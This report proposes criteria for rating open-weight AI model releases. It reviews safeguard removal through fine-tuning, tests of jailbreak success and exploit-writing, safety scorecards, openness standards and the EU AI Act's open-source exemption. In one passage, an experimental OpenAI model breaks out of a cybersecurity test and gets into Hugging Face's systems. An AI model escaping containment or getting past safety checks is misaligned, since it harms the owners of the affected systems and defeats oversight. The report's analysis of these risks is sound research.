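# Rating criteria for responsible open-weight model releases

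## What an open-weight release is and what a rating measures

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are numbers, and the largest open models have about a trillion of them. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit its examples, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned. This makes them the most important part of a release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that other people can use the weights to repurpose a model that took its developer enormous resources to train. Many developers publish the weights but keep back the training data or code, so openness comes in degrees.

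Anyone who holds the weights can change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style. The changed model is called a derivative model. People also make derivatives by merging the weights of two models, or by compressing a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

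A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, for example by teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. They build others around the model, such as a separate program that screens what users type. Fine-tuning can remove trained-in safeguards, sometimes by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking changes, and standard tests often missed the damage.

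### What a company gives up when it publishes weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers use the model by sending requests over the internet. Because the developer handles every request, it can ban accounts and monitor use, which can reveal a customer who splits one harmful project into many innocent-looking questions. It can limit how many requests a customer sends in an hour, which slows anyone searching by trial and error for wording that gets past a safeguard. It can also patch a weakness soon after someone reports it, roll back to an earlier version, or withdraw the model entirely.

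None of this works on a downloaded copy, which runs without any contact with the developer. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these options "are lost permanently" at release. Control then passes to whoever runs the copy. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that businesses must handle access, logging and monitoring themselves. A careful business will do that, but someone planning a crime won't restrict or monitor their own use.

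Many developers publish weights and also sell access to a copy of the model on their own servers. They can ban users of the hosted copy and screen their requests, which does some good because many people never download the weights. But these controls apply only to customers of that service. A rater can easily miss this when a developer describes its monitoring in detail without saying that it covers only the hosted copy. Such a description gives no evidence about the released weights.

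A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, because they are a file that is easy to copy. Deleting the original download page leaves the other copies in place, and they work as well as the original. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. This problem is milder for ordinary software, because most people who run a program with a security flaw want the fix, whereas someone who uses a model because its safeguards are weak has good reason to keep the old copy. The developer therefore has to finish any safety work on the weights before release.

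Recent tests suggest that the safeguards in several leading open models offer little protection even before anyone changes the weights. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its cyber tests of recent open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

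### Why people want open weights

AISI describes the benefits of open weights as well as the risks. An organisation can run the model without sending data to the provider, adapt it to its own task and pay only for computing. The provider cannot change or retire the organisation's copy. Amazon (2026) said it published the weights of its Ergo model partly because customers wanted this kind of control. For some users, the main benefit is running the model locally. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone.

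Open weights also let outsiders study a model without asking its maker. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, would be impossible without them because researchers need to look inside the model or alter it. Access matters to security workers too. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models. Hall recounts in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Their safeguards blocked analysis of some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

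Open-weight releases also add competition. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall he worries more broadly about leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies.

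It is harder to say how large these benefits are. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they relied on research on open science and open-source software. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, reports that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones in its own survey of developers. It attributes the gap to tooling rather than capability. A rating scheme should still count the benefits as real, because a scheme that gave its best marks for never releasing anything would not be measuring responsible release.

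### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable models at any given time are called the frontier, and they are closed. Analysts usually measure how far an open model lags behind the frontier by counting the days between when a closed model first reached a given score on a set of tests and when the open model matched it.

Open-weight models are a few months behind closed models in general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 index points, which is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate, listed among the findings at *Open-weight models*, was around three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures based on a different index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1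 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4 and grew only because time passed, so a lag means little without the date of measurement.

Cyber capability deserves separate figures because much of the current worry about open weights concerns hacking. For its July 2026 comparison, AISI gave models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven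 months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI cautioned against extending that trend. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in its records in April 2026, and nobody yet knew how soon open models would match them. Kimi K3's results provided some evidence later in July. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. In 41 tasks that tested writing exploits for the Chrome browser's code engine, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's estimate that the next leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was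 six to seven months behind, which is at the upper end of AISI's range. Since the two groups use different tests, this is weak evidence that the gap has widened, but it does count against the idea that the gap is steadily closing.

The choice of tests can change whether open models appear to lag more in overall ability or on cyber. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model six months older in overall ability and to one four months older on cyber, whereas Epoch AI's figures show a larger lag on cyber. Published figures may also understate the gap. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that holds generally, a measured gap of four months is closer to eight. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier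 with models they kept private. AISI, however, thinks its own setup slightly underrated the open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

Three to seven months seems a fair working range for the lag between the best closed systems and open-weight models in late 2026. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The length of the lag is a poor guide to how much harm a given model could do.

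The leading developers of open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) the GLM series, and DeepSeek the V4 models. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Chinese developers built seven of those eight. Other notable releases of 2026 include Amazon's Ergo, Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open and, from France, Mistral Large 4. Some companies release the weights of some models but not others. Alibaba released the weights of a large Qwen3 model in 2025, but Epoch AI's table lists its Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through Alibaba's interface. It therefore makes more sense to rate individual releases than to classify companies as open or closed.

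### What a rating measures

A rating turns a developer's conduct into a grade that people can compare across companies. Each criterion is one question, such as whether the developer tested the model before publishing its weights. The rater collects evidence and gives a score for each criterion, then decides how much each one counts. Most people call these multipliers weights, but "weighting" helps avoid confusion with model weights. The grade is the weighted average of the scores, which the rater calculates by multiplying each score by its weighting, adding the results, and dividing by the sum of the weightings.

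The weighting of criteria can determine which developer gets the higher grade. Suppose that developer A scores 8 out of 10 for testing and 2 for its licence, while developer B scores 4 and 9. If both criteria count equally, B wins by 6.5 to 5. If testing counts three times as much as the licence, A wins by 6.5 to 5.25. A reader who sees only the final grades cannot tell whether B was more careful or the rater cared more about licences, so a rater should publish the scores and weightings along with the grade.

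Size complicates the choice of criteria. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were roughly 400 times larger than others. Size is a rough guide to capability, and it would be odd to mark down the maker of a tiny model for skipping tests that make sense only for a very capable one.

Evidence is where open weights give a rater an unusual advantage. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model and test it, with no need for the developer's permission. What happened inside the company is much harder to see: which tests it ran, what it removed from the training data, whether a bad result would have stopped the release. For those questions raters depend largely on what the company discloses, and disclosures vary a great deal in quality. The following scale, which is this report's own illustration and not an established standard,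 grades the backing for a claim:

| Evidence level | What supports the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | No statement |
| 1 | A bare assertion |
| 2 | A published method and results |
| 3 | A result that outsiders have checked |

For example, in August 2026 Z.ai announced that its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. It would use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the criterion is whether the developer tested its safeguards before release, the announcement alone gets a 1. The rating would be 2 if Z.ai had published its tests and their results, and 3 if an outside group had then confirmed those results.

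After the model's release, outside researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so a rater would want a second group to repeat the measurement. Even if confirmed, the result would leave the claim about those two weeks at level 1, because testing the finished model cannot show what Z.ai did before releasing it. The result belongs under a separate criterion, whether the safeguards work, where it would be strong evidence for a low score. The evidence level measures only how far to trust a finding, so a finding with a high evidence level can still lead to a low score.

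## What existing scorecards and reviews ask of open-weight developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on how safely they develop and release their systems. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It published its first index in November 2024. The fourth, the Summer 2026 edition, came out in July and uses evidence up to June 3.

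The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. Most of the evidence comes from documents the companies have published, and the rest from journalists, outside tests and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. A panel of seven outside experts reads the evidence and gives each company a letter grade for each domain, though not every expert grades every domain. The letters are converted to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. A company's score for a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

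No company got more than a C+. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). Three companies failed: xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, the only three of the nine companies whose most capable models had public weights, are all in the bottom five. Gaps in what they published explain their grades more simply than a penalty for openness does. None of the three had published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All three also got an F for Risk Assessment because they had disclosed so little about their testing. Alibaba, which keeps its best model closed, got an F there too. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how carefully a company releases weights.

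The Index also omits some important open-weight developers, such as Moonshot AI and Amazon. The institute chose the nine companies mainly by their rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, on April 11, 2026, and also considered their investment in frontier systems and their region.

### The indicator on fine-tuning

One indicator, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", deals directly with the risks of published weights. Its definition distinguishes hosted fine-tuning from a full release. In hosted fine-tuning, a customer trains a model on the company's platform, where the company's safety filters keep running. In a full release, anyone can change the weights and perhaps disable every protection, unless the developer has made the safeguards tamper-resistant. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity, rather than only its inputs. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard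 withstands tampering for a given amount of effort by the attacker.

The Future of Life Institute does not publish a score for each indicator. Its staff write a short entry on each company, and the panel members read the entries before they grade the domain. The institute covered seven companies in its Summer 2025 edition, then added Alibaba that winter and Mistral in 2026. The table summarises what the entries record about weights, with "None" standing for "no tamper-resistant safeguards". It omits Anthropic because the company's entries list no published weights.

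| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Frontier model open; none | Frontier model open; none | Frontier model open; none |
| Z.ai | Frontier model open; none | Frontier model open; none | Frontier model open; none |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | Frontier model open; none |
| Meta | Frontier model open; none | Frontier model open; none | Frontier model closed; older Llama models open; none |
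| Alibaba | Not rated | Frontier model closed; Qwen3 models open; none | Frontier model closed; Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models open; none |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier model closed; Gemma 3 open; none | Frontier model closed; Gemma 3 open; none | Frontier model closed; Gemma 4 open; no remark on safeguards |
| OpenAI | No open models listed | Frontier model closed; gpt-oss open; none | Frontier model closed; gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard open; no remark on tamper resistance |
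| xAI | Frontier model closed; Grok 1 open; none | Frontier model closed; Grok 1 open; none | Frontier model closed; Grok 1 open; none |

Meta's entry changed the most. In both 2025 editions, its frontier model was Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. By June 2026 its flagship was Muse Spark, and the institute recorded the weights as protected. Meta got this better entry without making any released model safer, and people who downloaded Llama still have it. The entry also does not cover Meta's open-weight model, Muse Spark Open.

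The 2026 entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind no longer include the remark about missing safeguards, although neither describes any new tamper resistance. OpenAI's entry instead mentions that some of the company's open models support custom safety policies. Omitting the remark was probably a change of wording, but someone comparing the editions could mistake it for progress.

The institute gives little evidence for the remark where it does appear. Its entry for DeepSeek V4 links to the download page of an older model, DeepSeek-R1. The entry for GLM-5 links to GLM-4.6, and the one for Mistral Large 3 links to a Google search. A download page proves that the weights are public, but finding out how well the safeguards withstand tampering requires a test. The remark is probably true, but it is at level 1 on the evidence scale above.

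### What the indicator captures and misses

The indicator establishes whether a company has published the weights of its best model, which anyone can check. It also separates hosted fine-tuning from full release, so a company can't use controls that exist only on its own servers to earn credit for open weights.

It misses whether the developer tested the model before publishing it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see how dangerous someone else could make it. This is adversarial fine-tuning, further training meant to strip a model's safeguards or add harmful ability. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was one of the outside reviewers. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported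 adopting nine, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with the six most urgent.

Neither of the institute's entries on gpt-oss mentions this work. In Winter 2025, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1 got the same remark, even though OpenAI had published a study of what tampering could do to its model. The entries omit the study because the definition covers whether safeguards hold but not whether the developer checked, which someone judging whether a release was responsible needs to know.

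The Risk Assessment domain does not fill this gap, because it covers only each company's current flagship. For OpenAI that was GPT-5.5, a closed model. Under the institute's definition, a company with a well-tested closed flagship could publish the weights of a second, untested model without lowering its score in this domain. This is another reason to rate releases separately.

The entries also contain little about capability. The institute labels Grok 1 a non-frontier model, but it does not describe what harm people could do with any of the open models, which determines how much a missing safeguard matters.

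The indicator's place in the Index is also odd. The institute describes Current Harms as a domain for "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", but the entries record whether weights are public rather than any measured outcome. The same domain includes an indicator on user privacy, which counts open weights in a company's favour because customers can run the model on their own machines. DeepSeek and Z.ai both get a "yes" on that indicator. Open weights therefore count against a company under one indicator and for it under another, and both feed into a single grade.

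Outsiders can't calculate how much the fine-tuning indicator affects that grade, because the panel members choose their own weightings and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. If every indicator in the domain counted equally, this one would make up a ninth of a sixth of the overall score, or just under 2%. Raising a company from an F to an A+ on it would then add 0.08 points overall, which could reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba but of no other neighbours in the ranking.

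The published results suggest that the influence was small. Z.ai got a C- for Current Harms, while Meta, whose flagship model is closed, got a D-. In summarizing the panel's comments on the domain, the institute covers benchmark scores, harmful incidents and military work, but not fine-tuning or open weights. It recommends that DeepSeek publish a safety framework and governance structure, do more safety research and set up a whistleblower policy. DeepSeek could do all of this without changing how it releases weights, unless its new framework covered the subject.

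### What developers disclose about their open models

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, looked at open-weight models directly. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, and chose each one's most downloaded model. They then searched its technical report and documentation for five practices:

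- data filtering, which means removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it
- training designed to make the model resist tampering
- tests of the model after tampering
- staged release, which means widening access in steps, with the weights published last or not at all
- methods for tracing a model's copies and derivatives

Six of the ten developers mentioned data filtering or something close to it. Alibaba (Qwen3) and Google (Gemma 3) gave it one to three sentences, while IBM (Granite 3.3) gave it a whole section. Only OpenAI reported tests after tampering. No developer mentioned any of the other three practices. In total, the developers made seven of the 50 possible disclosures. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 contained none.

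They also checked six image and video models, mostly ones that earlier research had linked to deepfakes. They found mentions of data filtering for safety for only two, FLUX and Wan2.x, and no mention of the other practices for any of the six.

These results support the Future of Life Institute's remark about missing safeguards, since no developer in the sample reported training its model to resist tampering. They also show why the remark is of limited use. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. A rater who asks only whether a model is tamper-resistant will keep getting the same answer, so it makes more sense to ask how much effort an attacker would need.

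The researchers warn against using their table as a scorecard. They recorded how much a developer wrote about a practice and did not judge whether the practice worked. OpenAI got credit for a paragraph on data filtering, but the paper cites OpenAI's finding that an attempt at filtering had been ineffective for gpt-oss. A blank entry may mean only that a developer did the work without describing it, so it is a reason for a rater to give no credit yet and ask the developer for evidence.

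The table is already old. Casper and colleagues published the paper in March 2026 but counted downloads on October 15, 2025, before any of the recent models that worry cyber specialists, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, existed.

In a newer and larger review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The research organisation RAND published the review in May. They argue that existing evaluation practices, which developers designed largely for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones. They propose four approaches, which they call proportional evaluation, and checked how many each family fulfilled. Only one family fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none.

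*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes testing under adversarial fine-tuning as uncommon. This adds little independent support, because it cites both of these studies, and Stephen Casper is an author of both. However, a developer could easily refute the claim by pointing to a test it had published, so it seems safe to accept that published tests of this kind were rare up to April 2026.

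The Singapore document adds that nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate the worst a model could do after realistic tampering. Developers have no agreed standard for this test. Until there is one, a rater can reasonably give credit for a serious attempt whose method and results are public, even if another laboratory would have tested differently.

### Other raters

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. Its rating structure, which the Future of Life Institute borrowed for the Safety Frameworks domain, has four headings: identifying risks, analysing them against thresholds, treating them, and governing the whole process. These apply equally to open and closed models, but under risk treatment a company can earn credit for containment and for continuous monitoring throughout a model's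 life, neither of which is possible for downloaded copies.

SaferAI has also tested an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, directly. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Such testing is more useful to a rater than a judgement of a company's documents, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the test. But even if GLM-5.2 had refused every task, a rater would still not know whether the refusals could survive fine-tuning.

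AI Lab Watch, a site by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates how companies work to prevent catastrophic risks. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, so it can't be used to judge the open-weight releases of 2026. The institute uses it only as a source on companies' published safety research.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies voluntarily committed to develop frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. These commitments are another possible yardstick. The institute has an indicator for them, but its definition contains no separate requirement for open weights. Signing is also weak evidence of conduct. As of June 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had not published a framework, and commitments they had signed raised their Safety Frameworks grades only slightly. One panel member dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

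### The practices these instruments cover

Together, the scorecards and reviews point to nine practices that a rating of open-weight releases should cover. In the table below, "the Index" is the Future of Life Institute's, and "the disclosure table" is the one by Casper and colleagues. They mention some practices only elsewhere in their paper.

| Practice | Existing coverage |
|---|---|
| Testing after adversarial fine-tuning | The disclosure table |
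| Assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible | No direct coverage; the Index has an indicator for human uplift trials |
| Setting capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer will withhold or delay weights | The Index covers risk thresholds in general |
| Staged release and outside testing | The disclosure table covers staged release; the Index covers outside testing of flagships |
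| Data filtering | The disclosure table |
| Tamper resistance | The Index's fine-tuning indicator and the disclosure table |
| Releasing safety tools with the weights | Mentioned by Casper and colleagues, outside their table |
| Setting and enforcing rules on acceptable use | Mentioned by Casper and colleagues, outside their table |
| Monitoring derivative models | The disclosure table covers methods for tracing them |

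Marginal risk is the largest gap. A human uplift trial measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run one on the flagship model it assessed. Even a good trial would not settle the marginal risk of a release if it compared people who had the model with people who had no AI, because the volunteers might have done just as well with an open model that was already available.

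## Degrees of openness and exaggerated claims to it

Openness is not one of those nine practices, although developers often advertise it as a virtue of a release. The word can mean that anyone can download the model's weights, that outsiders can study and rebuild the model because the developer has published the training data, code and documentation, or that the licence lets people use the model as they like.

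Permissive licensing and detailed disclosure often do not go together. Z.ai released GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, but *GLM-5 Scales Up* lists its training data and method as undisclosed. BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together, came with detailed documentation of its data, which makes it much easier to study than GLM-5. However, *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) does not count BLOOM as open, because its licence restricts how people may use it.

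### Three ways to grade openness

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges releases along a scale with six levels:

- fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system
- gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps
- hosted: people use the model through a website or app
- cloud-based: customers' own software sends requests to the model, and the developer may let them fine-tune it
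- downloadable: people can get the weights, but the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data
- fully open: every part is public

Most open-weight models are at the downloadable level. The staged level fits awkwardly because it describes a release schedule, and a model can move out of that level over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Solaiman notes that it might now count as downloadable.

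The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the list of approved open-source software licences, uses a single pass-or-fail standard instead. Under its Open Source AI Definition 1.0, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That information must cover where the data came from and how the developer filtered it.

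The developer need not publish the data itself. The Open Source Initiative defends this choice in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, arguing that a stricter rule would leave open-source AI a tiny niche. Even so, few well-known models meet the definition. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the required data recipe.

White and colleagues distinguish which parts of a model the developer released, which they call completeness, from whether those parts have open licences. The word "open" tends to blur this distinction. Their framework has 17 components in three classes.

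| Class | What the developer releases |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model and its data |
| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus evaluation data, supporting tools, and the code for training, running and evaluating the model |
| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training |

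A Class III model can fail the Open Source AI Definition because its developer kept the training code private, and a model that meets the definition can fall short of Class I because its data is private. A developer that calls its model open source should therefore say which standard it means.

Under both schemes, a licence that forbids harmful uses counts against the release. A rater who added an openness score to a safety score could penalise and reward a developer for the same clause.

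### Open-washing

Open-washing means claiming credit for openness while withholding what openness is supposed to provide. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) tested such claims by grading models as open, partly open or closed on 14 dimensions. They illustrated the method with BloomZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, and Llama 2, which Meta had introduced as "the next generation of our open source large language model". The table shows some of their findings.

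| Component | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Published for training, fine-tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running the model |
| Original training data | Documented in detail | "A new mix of data from publicly available sources" |
| Data for instruction training | A named, documented dataset | More than a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
| Weights | Available | Available on request |
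| Scientific papers | Several, peer-reviewed | A company preprint |
| Licence | Open-source for the code; use restrictions on the weights | Meta's own, with use restrictions |

They then graded 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers described them as open. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered little beyond the weights. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral were in the lower ranks. The result depends heavily on the measure. Almost half of the text generators look open if only the weights count, but only a handful do if the test is whether their makers disclosed the instruction training.

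This is good evidence that the label doesn't match the product, but weaker evidence that the developer meant to mislead. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, there was no agreed definition of open-source AI, and White and colleagues attribute part of the mislabelling to confusion about licences designed for software. A rater can avoid the question of motive by comparing what the developer claimed with what people can download. A developer that calls its model "open-weight" and publishes only weights has made an accurate claim.

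A newer case is Proton's assistant Lumo, which the European Open Source AI Index, a public database of such gradings, described in August 2025 as "the least open 'open' AI assistant". Sometimes a model gets credit for openness before its weights are released. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* ranked it first among open models while listing its weights as "coming soon" and their licence as undisclosed. Raters should give no credit for weights until people can download them.

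### What European law offers an open model

The European Union's AI Act gives developers a legal reason to call a model open source. Under European Commission's *Article 53* and the article after it, the developer of a free and open-source general-purpose model escapes three duties:

- keeping technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities
- giving documentation to companies that build the model into their products
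- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. That summary is useful to a rater because it is public and developers of both open and closed models must provide one.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a model counts as open source for the purposes of the Act only if its weights are public, along with information on its architecture and use. Its licence must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a new licence once a product passes a certain number of users. Selling optional services alongside a free model is acceptable. The Commission also accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety,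 security or fundamental rights, so a licence can qualify under the Act and still fail White and colleagues' test.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which broadly means that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of such models have all the usual duties and must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

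The threshold may miss some very capable open models. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text. GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters at a time, and Z.ai first trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24

That is about two-thirds of the threshold, although later stages of training also count toward the total. GLM-5 scored highest among open-weight models on a leading capability index when it came out. If it stayed under the threshold and met the other conditions, it would keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it.

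Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worried in 2024 that the exemption would encourage companies to release weights and hide everything else. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) added that the Act never defines a free and open-source licence, which leaves room for abuse. The Commission's guidelines, published the following month, filled much of that gap, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The exemption deprives companies building on the model of more information than it does public raters, who would not have received the technical documentation anyway, because it would have gone to the authorities on request.

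Some developers may be relying on the exemption by mistake. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) suggests that people who publish models on Hugging Face may assume publishing there is enough, when many of those models lack the required documentation. Publishers who mentioned the Act often claimed compliance in a couple of sentences without explaining how they had achieved it. Such claims are at evidence level 1.

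### How current indexes score openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering something a company could disclose about how it builds, tests or distributes its flagship model. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95 and DeepSeek 32, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Their flagship models, listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) as Granite 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, both have public weights.

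The five open-weight developers in the index scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30, compared with about 35 for the closed developers. Part of the spread reflects how much effort companies put into reporting. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. IBM submitted its own, whereas the researchers had to compile DeepSeek's.

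Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* scores individual models out of 18 points and converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. Six points are for availability, split equally between access to the weights and how permissive the licence is, and twelve are for transparency about training data and methods. Olmo 3 7B Think, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, gets 16 points, or 89 out of 100. OpenAI's closed o3 gets 6 out of 100.

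Under the same rubric, a model with public weights, an unrestricted licence and no other disclosure would get six of 18 points, or 33%. None of the points depends on whether anyone tested the model for danger. Wan and colleagues count disclosures about risk evaluations, but a company can earn that credit whatever the results were. Neither index measures safety, and neither group claims that it does.

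### Whether openness deserves safety credit

The usual argument for giving safety credit for openness assumes that disclosure allows scrutiny, that scrutiny finds faults, and that people then fix them. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think there is a case that systems with public training data are safer because outsiders can audit them.

Disclosure allows scrutiny, but often only by people with a lot of money. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the chips needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally cost at least $200,000, and those for DeepSeek V3 $256,000, before servers. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as that Llama model. Renting the hardware is cheaper, and government institutes can afford it, but many academics can't afford to study the largest models closely. Solaiman also warned in 2023 that published datasets were so large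 that they were hard to analyse, and that few tools existed for the job.

There is better evidence that scrutiny finds faults. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse recount that auditors found pornography, misogyny and harmful stereotypes in LAION, which they could not have done if the dataset were secret. Published weights also help, since outsiders have used them to test the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But if nobody has reported a fault in a release, a rater needs to know whether anyone has looked for one.

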